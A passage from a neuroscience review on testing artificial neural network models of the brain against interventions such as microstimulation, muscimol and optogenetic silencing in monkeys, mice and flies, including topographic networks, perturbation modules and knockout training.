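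The two assignments may be compatible. Bashivan and colleagues controlled how strongly V4 sites fire, and most of that firing depends on the details of the picture. Sexton and Love measured the category information that V4 activity can give the rest of a network. That information may be carried by a small, later part of the same activity, so one area could do both. A network with connections from late layers back to early ones might reproduce both findings, but a strictly feedforward network would not.

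An experiment can be worth doing even if it doesn't single out one mechanism. The standard ResNet-50 and its adversarially trained counterpart were equally good models of IT until images made with the networks distinguished them. Grujičić and Illari themselves accept that interventions of this kind reduce underdetermination by adding constraints. I think this answers their argument from conflicting assignments. But neither experiment changed activity inside the brain and tested a network's advance prediction of how that change would affect a choice.

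Silencing IT could also decide between the two accounts of V4. If IT sends category information back to V4, silencing IT should make V4 activity worse at driving a late layer, especially late in the response, and should have much less effect on how well a middle layer predicts V4's firing. If V4 gets category information only from earlier areas, silencing IT should not reduce that information. The experimenters would have to check that V4 had not simply lost excitation from IT, as HVC did when Nif fell silent.

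## Stimulating and inactivating visual cortex to test vision networks

If a network recognises objects the way inferior temporal (IT) cortex does, silencing part of its IT layer should cause the same mistakes as silencing the corresponding part of a monkey's brain. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, measured those mistakes in two monkeys that had learned to tell apart an elephant, a bear, a dog, a plane and a chair. On each trial, the monkey saw one of these objects for a tenth of a second, from an unpredictable viewpoint, and then chose between two objects by looking at one of them. Each session mixed six or ten pairs of objects at random. The researchers injected a microlitre of muscimol at each of 25 sites in IT, one site at a time, which strongly suppresses neurons in a region about 2.5 mm across. They compared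 the monkey's choices while a site was suppressed with its choices in the sessions before and after.

They scored each pair by *d*′, which measures how well the monkey separates two objects regardless of any preference for one answer:

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A monkey that chooses "dog" for 84% of the dogs and 16% of the bears has a *d*′ of about 2. Silencing a site lowered *d*′ by 0.2 on average, which would take this monkey from 84% to about 82% correct. But the loss was concentrated in particular pairs. The researchers used half of the trials to find the pairs that each site affected most and least, and measured the deficits in the other half. The most affected pairs lost 0.44 on average. The least affected lost 0.06, which is within the noise. A typical site mattered for about a quarter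 of the pairs.

Inactivating different sites impaired discrimination between different pairs of objects. Sites less than 1 mm apart had almost the same pattern of deficits (a noise-corrected correlation of 0.92), and the similarity decreased with distance. At 11 sites, the researchers had also recorded nearby neurons. They could predict which pairs would be impaired by looking at how well these neurons distinguished the two objects, but not by looking at how strongly the neurons responded to them. The network units that respond most strongly to dogs may therefore well be the wrong ones to silence.

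Small deficits were to be expected, since one injection reaches only a small part of IT on one side of the brain. But Rajalingham and DiCarlo also cite experiments in which removing large parts of IT on both sides lowered performance by only 10 to 15%, when a complete loss would have been 40%. The animals may have compensated for the missing tissue. A strictly feedforward network would fail completely without its IT layer, so it could not reproduce this result.

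### Face cells, face areas and illusory faces

Most earlier interventions in IT targeted clusters of neurons that respond to faces. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) electrically stimulated these neurons while monkeys classified pictures as faces or not. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) suppressed clusters of them with light and with muscimol while monkeys judged whether a face was male or female. Moeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face areas while monkeys identified faces. In all three studies, changing the neurons' activity changed the monkeys' judgements.

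*A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, the muscimol study described earlier, shows how much one area can matter. The experimenters silenced just one of the 12 areas in the monkey's face network, on one side of the brain, and the monkeys became worse at detecting faces even though they could look around freely. Leakage of the drug is an unlikely explanation, because the team tracked where it went and compared injections inside the area with injections outside it.

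Face areas influence one another, which makes it harder to say what a silenced area contributed. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* reports the effects of injecting muscimol into four face areas, singly and in pairs, as measured by functional MRI in the other areas and in the amygdala. The influences ran in both directions and along parallel routes. A deficit after silencing one area may therefore come partly from changes in another. A feedforward network has no counterpart to the backward influences.

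The category a site prefers also only partly predicts the effect of stimulating it. In *It is not just the category*, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) stimulated a region of macaque IT that responds to bodies. They concluded that the effects on the monkeys' categorisation depended on interacting factors, only one of which was the preferred category.

Two patients have described what they saw while researchers stimulated face-selective cortex. Schalk and colleagues (2017) studied a 26-year-old with epilepsy who had 188 electrodes on the surface of the brain to locate the source of the seizures. When they stimulated a face-selective region, the patient saw an illusory face on top of whatever object was in view. When they stimulated colour-selective sites, the patient saw rainbows.

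The other patient, in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, had three face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus, which contains the FFA. Stimulating one of them distorted his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper, and he saw a face even with his eyes closed. Stimulating the other two had no such effect, although they were only 1 cm away. Because all three sites responded to faces, recordings of their preferences would not have told them apart. These reports cover only two people, but they provide a demanding test for a network, which would have to predict which face-selective sites change what a person sees when stimulated.

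### Networks whose units have a place in the cortex

An ordinary vision network cannot predict the effects of stimulating the cortex with an electrode, because the current affects neurons that lie close together and the network does not specify where its units would lie in the cortex. A unit's position in a layer, if it has one, reflects only which part of the image the unit responds to.

A topographic network fills this gap. Its designers give every unit a fixed place on a flat sheet that represents a piece of cortex, then train the network both to do its task and to make neighbouring units respond alike. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) developed one that predicts the responses and spatial layout of several visual areas.

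Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, trained similar networks for a stimulation experiment. The task was to produce similar activity for two altered copies of the same photograph, without any labels for the objects. To this they added a spatial penalty in each layer. For many pairs of units, they calculated the correlation *r* between the two units' responses and a measure of closeness,

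*D* = 1/(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the distance between the units on the sheet. Two units in the same place have a *D* of 1, and two units at a distance of 9 have a *D* of 0.1. The penalty is

SL = 1 − Corr(*r*, *D*),

which is 0 when similarity of response follows closeness perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. After training, the early layers had smooth maps of preferred orientation, as V1 does, and the deepest layer had clusters of units that preferred particular categories, such as faces.

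An otherwise identical network without the penalty explained 27% of the variance in recordings from one monkey's IT, about as much as the best topographic network. Similarity scores therefore could not distinguish the two networks, although only the topographic one predicts the effects of stimulating through an electrode.

The layout matters because it affects how many units of the same kind an intervention reaches. Suppose a tenth of the units in a layer respond to faces and a simulated current reaches 100 units. If the units are arranged at random, the current will drive about 10 face units and 90 others, and their effects will largely blur together. If the face units form a cluster and the electrode is inside it, the current might drive 90 face units and 10 others, which could easily make the rest of the network respond to a picture more as it would to a face.

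### Turning current, light and drugs into changes in units

Researchers also need a rule for how much each unit should change. Such a rule is called a perturbation module. It takes the settings of the experiment, such as the current or the amount of drug, and gives the change in activity at each point on the sheet. For microstimulation, Mehrer and colleagues used

Δ*r*(*d*) = min(*r*_base + γ*f*, *r*_max) × exp(−*d*/λ(*I*)).

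Here *d* is the distance from the electrode in millimetres, *f* is the number of pulses per second and *I* is the current. The first factor is the change in firing rate at the electrode, which grows with the pulse rate and levels off at *r*_max. The second factor makes the change shrink with distance. If the first factor were 90 spikes per second, a unit at distance λ would gain 33 spikes per second and one at twice that distance would gain 12. A larger current increases λ, so the effect spreads further.

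The baseline rate *r*_base is 30 spikes per second, which is typical of IT, and the ceiling *r*_max is 200, to prevent unrealistically high firing. The researchers based the gain γ and the spread λ on earlier measurements of how neurons respond to stimulation.

The formula leaves out passing fibres and the inhibition that follows a pulse. It also assumes that firing rises linearly with the pulse rate up to the ceiling, contrary to what Wu and colleagues found. Taken literally, it counts the baseline as part of the change, so even the slowest pulses would add at least 30 spikes per second beside the electrode. The formula may still correctly predict which of two sites will have the larger effect, but its predictions of how large either effect will be are hard to trust.

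### Reproducing five published results

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, built perturbation modules for microstimulation, muscimol and suppression with light. They set the parameters from each method's effects on neurons, without fitting anything to an animal's behaviour. They then simulated four monkey studies, which tested face classification, face identification, object recognition and judging whether a face was male or female. The last study gave two results, one for light and one for muscimol, making five in total.

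The topographic network reproduced the main qualitative finding of all five studies, while a network with a random layout reproduced only one. This is impressive for a model that nobody had fitted to the experiments, but the scoring was lenient because it ignored the size of the effects. The researchers also claim success only for the half of the visual field opposite the intervention, where the effects in animals are usually strongest.

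An earlier comparison that used numerical measures instead of a pass mark was less favourable. In *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) trained ten topographic versions of AlexNet and set patches of neighbouring units to zero. They measured the size of the resulting deficits and how few object pairs were affected, then compared both measures with the data from the same 25 injection sites. The topographic networks matched the data only "slightly better" than networks with a random layout. The later network used different training and a more realistic model of the drug, which may explain some of the improvement. But scoring every result as a pass or a failure can also turn a small numerical advantage into a large one.

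Even a perfect score against a random layout would be stronger evidence about how the units are arranged than about what they compute. Four of the five results concern faces, and any network with its face units grouped in one place will probably judge faces less well when researchers silence that place, whether the units detect eyes, outlines or whole faces. Beating the random layout shows that the clusters matter. To learn whether the network and the monkey detect faces in the same way, researchers would need to compare networks that all have face clusters but reach them by different steps, using an intervention for which the networks' predictions differ.

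The object-recognition data would suit such a comparison better because they contain a whole pattern of deficits for each site. A researcher could compare recordings to find the position on the network's sheet that matches each injection site, silence it, and predict which pairs of objects the monkey will confuse. The best local recordings already predict these patterns, so they would set a standard for the network.

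### Letting a network choose where to stimulate

Mehrer and colleagues went further by using networks to plan an experiment. Two to four days before each stimulation session, they recorded responses to 4,000 computer-generated pictures from grids of electrodes in the IT of two macaques, and compared them with the activity of their candidate networks. They chose the networks and electrode grids whose responses matched best. On each chosen network's sheet, they then moved and turned a simulated grid of 64 electrodes until its responses matched the real ones as closely as possible. This paired every real electrode with a place in the network.

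They also needed pictures for which slight electrical stimulation might change the monkey's choice. For each site, they used the recordings and an image generator to make series of seven pictures, ranging from one that should strongly reduce the site's activity to one that should strongly increase it, while activity at the other sites stayed the same. On each trial, the monkey saw one picture from a series for 200 milliseconds. It then saw the two pictures from the ends of the series and looked at the one that seemed more similar to the first. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters stimulated one electrode with 50 μA at 300 pulses per second for 200 milliseconds.

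The network did the same task. It compared its deepest layer's activity for the sample with that for each end picture and chose the end picture with the more similar activity. The researchers then applied the perturbation module and repeated the comparison. For both the monkey and the network, they plotted how often it chose one end of the series for each of the seven pictures. They measured the effect of stimulation as the change in the area under this curve. The network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so they averaged its choices over 30 series per site to get a smooth curve.

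| | Monkey | Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | Average shift in the monkey's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | First | *r* = 0.58, *p* = 0.024 | Not significantly above zero |
| Experiment 1 | Second | *r* = 0.53, *p* = 0.019 | Not significantly above zero |
| Experiment 2 | First | *r* = 0.09, *p* = 0.8 | Above zero, *p* = 0.043, Cohen's *d* = 0.67 |

(The exact correlation for experiment 2 comes from an earlier version of the paper, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025).)

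In experiment 1, the monkeys' shifts tended to be larger for the sites and pictures where the network predicted larger shifts, but the average shift was not significantly above zero. These findings are compatible because, for example, if the network predicts shifts of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and the monkey's shifts are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the correlation is perfect but the monkey's average shift is zero. In this example, the network ranks the sites correctly but overestimates every effect and gets the direction of one wrong. Mehrer and colleagues likewise report that their network tended to overestimate the effects. The correlations are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.89 in the first monkey and 0.16 to 0.85 in the second.

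Experiment 2 allowed electrodes to be closer together, which gave the researchers more candidate sites. But the implants were failing by then, so only the first monkey could take part, and the number of sites tested fell from 13 to 9. The monkey's choices shifted in the intended direction, but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a *p* of about 0.09. The correlation with the network's predictions had disappeared, which the researchers attribute mainly to the declining signal. Chance could also explain it, since even if the true correlation were 0.55, a sample of nine sites would give a correlation of 0.09 or less about one time in ten. Experiment 2 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the correlation.

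So neither experiment showed both effects, and the one in experiment 2 may have depended little on the network. The researchers made the pictures from the monkey's own recordings, so that each series followed the preferences of the site they were going to stimulate. Someone without a topographic network could have made the same pictures, stimulated the same electrode and perhaps seen the same shift. Mehrer and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sites and pictures, and they name this baseline as a next step. Surgeons have since removed the implants from both animals, so testing it will require new implants.

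The correlation in experiment 1 is better evidence for the network because it depends on the network's predictions for individual sites. Here, too, a simpler predictor should be tested. Before running the simulations, the team ranked the series by how steadily each one changed the activity of its site. If this steadiness predicted the monkeys' shifts as well as the full simulation did, the network's later steps would have added nothing to the prediction.

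Mehrer and colleagues also used an image generator to visualize what stimulation does inside the network. They learned a linear map from the network's deepest layer to the generator, stimulated face-selective places on the sheet, and compared the images generated before and after. In some images, a cat's tail turned into a second face or a bear's face grew larger. Stimulating places with little face selectivity did not reliably produce such changes. The results resemble the faces that Schalk's patient saw, but these examples used a simulated current of 1,000 μA, twenty times the current in the monkey experiment. The resemblance is a reason to test the network's predictions in patients, since nobody has yet compared its images with what a person saw during stimulation at a matching site.

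### Preliminary results from driving IT with light

Two conference posters from May 2026 describe more direct tests of what stimulation does inside IT. Both are preliminary and come from Arash Afraz's laboratory at the US National Institute of Mental Health.

In *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT*, Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2026) investigated why IT neurons fire strongly when a picture appears and then settle to a lower rate. Each neuron might tire, or other neurons might suppress it. The team took a network whose units tire with use and adjusted how quickly they tire until each unit's response to pictures matched a recorded neuron's. They then shone light on the real neurons for 200 milliseconds and gave the units a pulse of the same strength. The units reproduced the neurons' responses to weak light but not to stronger light, so fatigue alone cannot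 explain the responses and other neurons must contribute.

The team fitted this network to pictures and tested it on stimulation, so the fitting did not guarantee the agreement for weak light. The failure suggests that a perturbation module that only adds activity to each unit may work for weak stimulation but fail for strong stimulation, when the neurons' effects on one another become important.

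*How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* (Karami, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) investigates why monkeys detect stimulation of IT least well when the screen is blank, as the team had found earlier. In recordings from one monkey, light increased IT firing by similar amounts with and without a picture, which is evidence against the explanation that IT itself cancels the added activity when it is otherwise quiet. When the team analysed how reliably the recorded activity would reveal the stimulation, the rate of correct detection was lowest for the blank screen, at 74% compared with 92%. The team suggests that later areas respond only when total activity crosses a threshold, which the stimulation reaches more easily if a picture has already raised the activity.

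The monkey was not reporting the stimulation during these recordings, so the threshold remains a hypothesis. If the threshold exists, a network that lacks it in its later stages could reproduce the change in IT exactly and still predict the wrong behaviour. Tests of topographic networks have concentrated on how activity spreads within IT, and they would also need to check how the added activity affects the stages after IT.

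### A shared variable or a matching site

The four questions for judging a matched intervention give these studies a mixed result.

| | Schrimpf and colleagues | Mehrer and colleagues | Dinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they name an internal variable and locate it in both systems? | No, beyond a preference for faces or objects | No, only a site and the pictures it prefers | No, only the firing of single neurons |
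| Did they set it to a chosen, natural value in both? | No, they suppressed activity or added to it | No, they added activity and did not record the result | No, but they matched the size of the added activity |
| Did they fix the network and mapping before the test? | Yes | Yes | Yes, after fitting the units to responses to pictures |
| Did the result favour the model over a rival? | Only over a random layout | Not yet | It counted against fatigue as the whole explanation |

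The three studies do best on the third question. All three teams finalized their networks before simulating the interventions, and Mehrer and colleagues also made their predictions before stimulating the monkeys. These predictions are an advance on similarity scores because they concern what happens when someone changes the brain.

Mehrer and colleagues paired an electrode with a location on the network's sheet and checked whether stimulating both had similar effects. The variable that each site might carry is how closely a picture resembles one end of the site's series. In this task, that variable adds hardly any information about how the monkey or the network reaches an answer, because the picture's position in the series is the input and the end it is closer to is the answer. The experiment therefore tests a match between a site and a behaviour. It would support a shared high-level model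 only in combination with a claim about what the sites represent and how later stages combine those representations.

The muscimol data illustrate how to test such a claim. In the two-step model, the monkey first decides whether a picture shows an animal and then which one it is. If silencing a site fixed the first decision at "not an animal", the monkey should struggle with every pair of animals but have no trouble telling a chair from a plane. Fixing it at "animal" should have the opposite effect. At one site that Rajalingham and DiCarlo describe in detail, silencing impaired the monkey's ability to tell a chair from a plane and a dog from a bear, but not a dog from an elephant, which fits neither prediction.

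That result comes from only one site, and a region 2.5 mm wide may carry a mixture of variables, so it does not rule out the two-step model. Still, the deficits had a fairly simple structure, with three underlying patterns accounting for more than 90% of the variation across 17 sites and six pairs of objects. These patterns have not yet been interpreted. If someone could say what each one represents, and find activity in a network that represents the same thing, silencing or shifting that activity in both systems would test a shared model much better than comparing overall accuracy.

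A few stimulation experiments have already targeted properties with clear names. Verhoef and colleagues (2012) showed that manipulating IT neurons selective for three-dimensional shape influenced whether monkeys judged a surface convex or concave. Baba and colleagues ran a similar experiment on gloss, with a design that would suit a comparison with a network. In each of 53 sessions of 210 trials, they stimulated either a gloss-selective site or a site without gloss selectivity, delivering 35 μA on half of the trials, while a monkey judged how glossy a surface was. Where stimulation had a significant effect, it almost always shifted the whole curve of choices sideways without changing its slope.

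We would expect a sideways shift if the current added a fixed amount to a variable that represents gloss, because every surface would then look glossier by the same amount. If the current had merely added noise or distracted the monkey, the curve would probably have become flatter. A researcher could look for activity that represents gloss in a task-trained network, add a fixed amount to it, and check whether the network's curve shifts in the same way.

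When the task is to judge gloss, gloss is very close to the answer, which makes it hard to show that it is an intermediate variable. A second task would help, such as deciding whether an object is metal or rubber, where gloss is only one clue among several. If the same stimulation made a rubber ball look more metallic to the monkey, and the same change in the network shifted its output towards "metal", this would be evidence that both use gloss as an intermediate variable. The network should also predict how much the effect weakens when other clues, such as colour, clearly indicate rubber.

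## Silencing neurons in flies and mice to test fitted networks

The topographic networks that researchers compared with monkeys learned from photographs and were not fitted to a monkey's behaviour. In other studies, researchers fit a network to recordings of an animal, then silence some of the animal's neurons and the corresponding units in the network. The two interventions are easier to match because each unit represents a particular neuron or type of neuron from the start. But a network can reproduce the recordings almost perfectly and still respond to silencing quite differently from the animal.

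### Two neurons and a hidden third

Suppose an experimenter records two neurons, X and Y, and notes whether each fires in a series of short time windows. In one possible circuit, X excites Y. X fires in half of the windows, and Y fires in 82% of the windows in which X fires and 18% of the others. In another possible circuit, X and Y have no connection, but a third neuron, Z, which the experimenter is not recording, excites both. Z is active in half of the windows. X and Y each have a 90% chance of firing when Z is active and a 10% chance when it is not, independently of each other.

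| | X excites Y | Z excites both |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 41% | 41% |
| Only X fires | 9% | 9% |
| Only Y fires | 9% | 9% |
| Neither fires | 41% | 41% |
| Y fires while the experimenter silences X | 18% | 50% |

In both circuits, the correlation between X and Y is 0.64, and Y fires in 18% of the windows in which X happens to be quiet. The circuits behave differently only when an experimenter silences X, because Z can still excite Y.

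A fitted network with one unit for X and one for Y can match the recordings exactly by connecting X to Y. If Z actually drives both neurons, this network wrongly predicts that silencing X will cut Y's firing from 50% to 18%. A network with the connection running from Y to X fits just as well. It correctly predicts that silencing X has no effect on Y, but wrongly predicts that silencing Y will change X's firing. Recording X and Y for longer would not reveal these errors, but recording Z would, because X and Y are independent given Z's activity.

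### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

Real recordings miss most of the neurons in a circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in artificial circuits whose mechanism they knew. Each circuit had to keep a running total of an incoming signal, which requires sustaining activity that would otherwise fade.

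One way to hold a signal is self-excitation. If a unit's activity normally fades with a time constant τ, feeding back a fraction *a* of that activity stretches the time constant to τ/(1 − *a*). With τ at 10 milliseconds and *a* at 0.99, the activity lasts about a second. A line attractor is a circuit that uses balanced feedback of this kind to hold any value along a continuous scale. The other way is a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes the signal to the next without sustaining it. A hundred stages at 10 milliseconds each also hold the signal for about a second.

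The team recorded 5% of the neurons in a line attractor and in a chain, and fitted a model with five internal variables to each recording. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, and both came out as line attractors. This was correct for the first circuit but wrong for the chain, which has no slow time constant. The model fitted to the chain had one that was more than 64 times its next slowest. The mistake arose because five stages of 10 milliseconds each could hold a signal for only 50 milliseconds, so a model that small can produce a long memory only through self-excitation. Since the fitted model was a line attractor for either circuit, finding one in a network fitted to a brain is weak evidence of which circuit the brain has.

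Qian and colleagues also show that fitting recovers the true connections of a linear network if every neuron is recorded, the data are unlimited and the fitted network obeys the same equations as the real one. Matching the equations matters as much as recording every neuron. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that inference methods go wrong in strongly connected circuits even with large amounts of data from every neuron, typically by inferring connections where there are none. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces the error to a mismatch between the process that generated the data and the statistical model used to analyse them.

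For example, suppose that Z's firing rate can be low, medium or high, that X and Y each fire only when Z's rate is high, and that the experimenter now records all three neurons. A linear model that predicts Y from X and Z gives all the weight to X, because X's activity already reflects the threshold, which a linear model cannot apply to Z. The model therefore includes a connection from X to Y that the neurons do not have.

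Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) suggests that inference might be less biased if researchers measure the circuit just after a simple suppressive input has pushed it far from its usual state. This again requires intervening on the circuit as well as recording it, though a fairly crude intervention may be enough.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) applies the question to the standard equations for a single neuron. It concludes that a model trained on current and voltage may recover the neuron's hidden states without recovering the dynamics that produce them.

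### Predicting the effect of silencing in mice

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested fitted networks on silencing experiments left out of the fitting. They compared two kinds of recurrent network. In a standard network, any unit can excite some units and inhibit others, anywhere in the network. The constrained network has four features taken from biology: each unit either only excites or only inhibits others (Dale's law), inhibitory units connect only within their own area, connections between areas are sparse, and units send spikes instead of continuous signals.

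They began with a problem like that of X, Y and Z, but with two brain areas, A and B, that are either both active or both quiet. Suppose an outside input activates A on half of the trials, and A always activates B. Silencing B then leaves A active on 50% of trials. Alternatively, each area might activate the other and have its own outside input, which arrives on 29% of trials. At least one input then arrives on about 50% of trials (1 − 0.71²), so the recordings look the same, but silencing B leaves A active on only 29% of trials.

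The team built two simulated circuits on this pattern, each with 500 spiking neurons. One was feedforward, and the other was recurrent, with connections from B back to A. They fitted networks to each circuit's ordinary activity and then drove or silenced B in both the circuit and the network. The table gives the distance between A's activity in the circuit and in the network, with and without the intervention, so smaller numbers are better.

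| Fitted network | Feedforward circuit, ordinary trials | Feedforward circuit, B altered | Recurrent circuit, ordinary trials | Recurrent circuit, B altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
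| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Constrained, without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary trials, with the standard one slightly ahead, but the standard network did much worse after an intervention. Dale's law and local inhibition made the clearest difference. Removing spikes had no significant effect, and the results without sparse connections varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion.

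These two rules help because the light silences an area through its inhibitory neurons. If one of those neurons has an excitatory connection in the fitted network, or a connection to another area, the error may be harmless on ordinary trials because other errors cancel it. When the light drives all the inhibitory neurons at once, the errors no longer cancel.

The real data came from mice that had learned to report a whisker touch by licking a spout. On half of the trials, a whisker was deflected, a tone followed one second later, and the mouse could then lick for water. On the other trials there was no touch, and licking led to a time-out. Sourmpis and colleagues took 250 recorded neurons from each of six areas: the primary and secondary whisker sensory areas, the primary and secondary whisker motor areas, the anterior lateral motor cortex, and the tongue and jaw motor cortex. They gave each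 of the 1,500 neurons its own unit and fitted the network to the neurons' activity and the movements of the jaw. The neurons came from many sessions, so no single mouse had this exact set.

In separate sessions, the experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the touch, the delay or the period for licking. The team did the same to the networks and compared the change in how often mouse and network licked. If silencing an area lowered the mouse's rate by 40 percentage points and the network's by 25, the error would be 15 points. The average error was 21 points for the standard network and 16 for the constrained one (*p* = 0.014). Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement. Yet the standard network had fitted ordinary trials at least as well, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76, so choosing a network by its fit to the recordings would have selected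 the worse predictor of silencing.

An error of 16 points is still large, and hard to judge without knowing the error of a model that always predicts no change. The constrained network predicted the effects well for the primary whisker sensory area and the two areas closest to licking, but underestimated the effects of silencing the other three areas. The test was also not completely blind, because the team chose the strength of simulated light that best reproduced the mice's licking. This may have favoured the constrained network if they tuned the strength for that network alone.

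The reviews, which eLife published with the paper, raised other reservations. One reviewer saw no evidence for an early claim that spikes improved the predictions, and Sourmpis and colleagues agreed and reworded the claim. The same reviewer asked for more measures of fit on the mouse data, but the team could not provide them for neural activity under silencing because nobody had recorded neurons in the sessions with light. The network may therefore lick as often as the mouse but through a different mechanism. Another reviewer could not tell how many random starting points each result rested on, and the team answered that it was three to six.

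That reviewer also suggested that including some silencing trials in the training data might reduce the need for the biological constraints. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve the predictions, but they had too few such trials, and using them would have defeated the purpose of the test. They argue that some interventions must always stay out of the fitting. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) includes interventions in the fitting and applies its method to people with electrodes in the brain. It gives conditions under which the data determine a circuit's hidden variables up to a linear remixing and a shift.

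Knowing the wiring can also help determine what recordings alone cannot. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish, where the true connections are known. A model without constraints largely missed the input that one group of neurons received from another, and reproduced its effect with false connections inside the receiving group. A second model was constrained by which connections existed between the groups, but not by their strengths. It recovered the sign and pattern of those strengths. After a strong perturbation, it returned to rest almost as the true circuit did, while the unconstrained model oscillated.

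In a fitted network that passes such tests, researchers could also calculate how a slight change in activity would alter the output, which distributed alignment search requires and a living brain does not allow. If *Y* is the total movement of the jaw and *u* is the input to a neuron at some moment, then for small changes

Δ*Y* ≈ Σ (d*Y*/d*u*) Δ*u*,

where the sum runs over the stimulated neurons and moments. Sourmpis and colleagues used this formula to pick 20 neurons at a time whose stimulation should increase or reduce the movement, and the movement changed as predicted. But they stimulated the same network that they had used for the calculation, so the result confirms the approximation and not the network's likeness to a mouse. A real mouse would be a much harder test.

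### Knockout training in courting flies

Another approach is to fit the network to the interventions themselves. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) did this for male fruit flies, which chase a female and sing to her by vibrating a wing. Visual signals reach the male's central brain through about 200 types of visual projection neuron. The team studied the main group, which has 57 known types. All the neurons of one type send their signals to the same small cluster of tissue, so it makes sense to treat each type as a separate channel.

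The procedure, which they call knockout training, went as follows:

1. They silenced 23 of the types (in two cases a pair of types together), one per group of males, by genetically blocking transmission at the neurons' synapses. They filmed and recorded 384 of these males with a female, along with 75 males whose neurons were intact.
2. From the positions of the two flies, they reconstructed what the male saw at each moment.
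3. They built a network that takes the last ten images, about 300 milliseconds, and passes them through a vision stage to a layer of just 23 units. A further stage turns the activity of these units into six outputs: three for the male's movement and three for the kinds of song.
4. They assigned one unit to each silenced type, in numerical order.
5. They trained the network to predict what the male did next. Whenever an example came from a male with a silenced type, they set that type's unit to zero.

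The order in step 4 does not matter, because the units are interchangeable before training. The zeros in step 5 tie each unit to its cell type. Suppose that only LPLC1 signals how large the female looks, and that the male uses this signal to set his speed. Males without LPLC1 would then not adjust their speed to her size. If another unit in the network also carried her size, the network would still use it when LPLC1's unit was set to zero, and would mispredict how these males behave. Training therefore removes information about size from the other units and leaves it in LPLC1's.

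In simulations, the method correctly identified both the activity and the role of every cell type whose silencing changed the behaviour. It cannot identify a type whose silencing doesn't affect the behaviour. It also could not distinguish two types if silencing either one had exactly the same effect, because swapping their labels would not change the fit.

The trained network predicted the differences in average behaviour between the silenced groups, but this is a modest test because the test data were three-second stretches from the same flies as the training data, and every neuron type silenced in the test had also been silenced in training.

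Neural activity provided a better test, because the network had never been given any. Cowley and colleagues recorded five of the cell types in 25 other males as they walked on a ball and watched a moving spot or a simulated female. For the simulated female, each unit's activity captured about 35% of the variance in its own cell type's responses, after correction for noise. Each comparison used only that one unit, with a fitted threshold and short smoothing filter, whereas most encoding models can combine thousands of units to predict one neuron.

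The team also built three control networks of the same design. One was trained with a randomly chosen unit set to zero for each silenced male, another was trained with no units set to zero, and the third was untrained. The knockout network predicted the neurons better than any of them, so the gain came from switching off the right unit. The controls are less useful for behaviour, because the training of the first two included no information about which type was silent, and they therefore could not have predicted how the groups differed.

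When the team instead predicted each cell type from a fitted weighted sum of all 23 units, the figure rose from 35% to about 65%, so much of the information about a cell type was in units assigned to other types. Some of the discrepancy may come from the flies' state, since visual neurons respond differently in courting males than in tethered males watching a screen. Ten networks trained from different starting weights agreed with one another more than the control networks did, but not completely. For its detailed analysis, the team used the one that best predicted both behaviour and neural responses out of these ten.

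That analysis suggests that many cell types drive courtship together, including some known for their role in escape. Silencing one unit at a time barely affected the network's predictions for normal males, while silencing certain groups had a large effect. This agrees with the experiments, in which silencing a single cell type never made a male behave as if blind. For this analysis, the team held each silenced unit at its average activity instead of at zero, because zero can be far outside a unit's normal range.

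Nobody has yet silenced the predicted combinations in flies. The 23 types form 253 possible pairs, and testing them all with about 17 males per condition, as in the original experiment, would take over 4,000 recordings. It would be more practical to start with the pairs for which the network's prediction differs most from the sum of the two separate effects. That sum is an obvious alternative prediction, and calculating it doesn't require a network.

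Genetic silencing also shares a drawback with lesions. The affected neurons had probably been silent for days before the test, so the rest of the brain may have adapted. In that case, setting a unit to zero in the network represents both the loss of a cell type and the brain's compensation for it.

### A fly brain built from its wiring diagram

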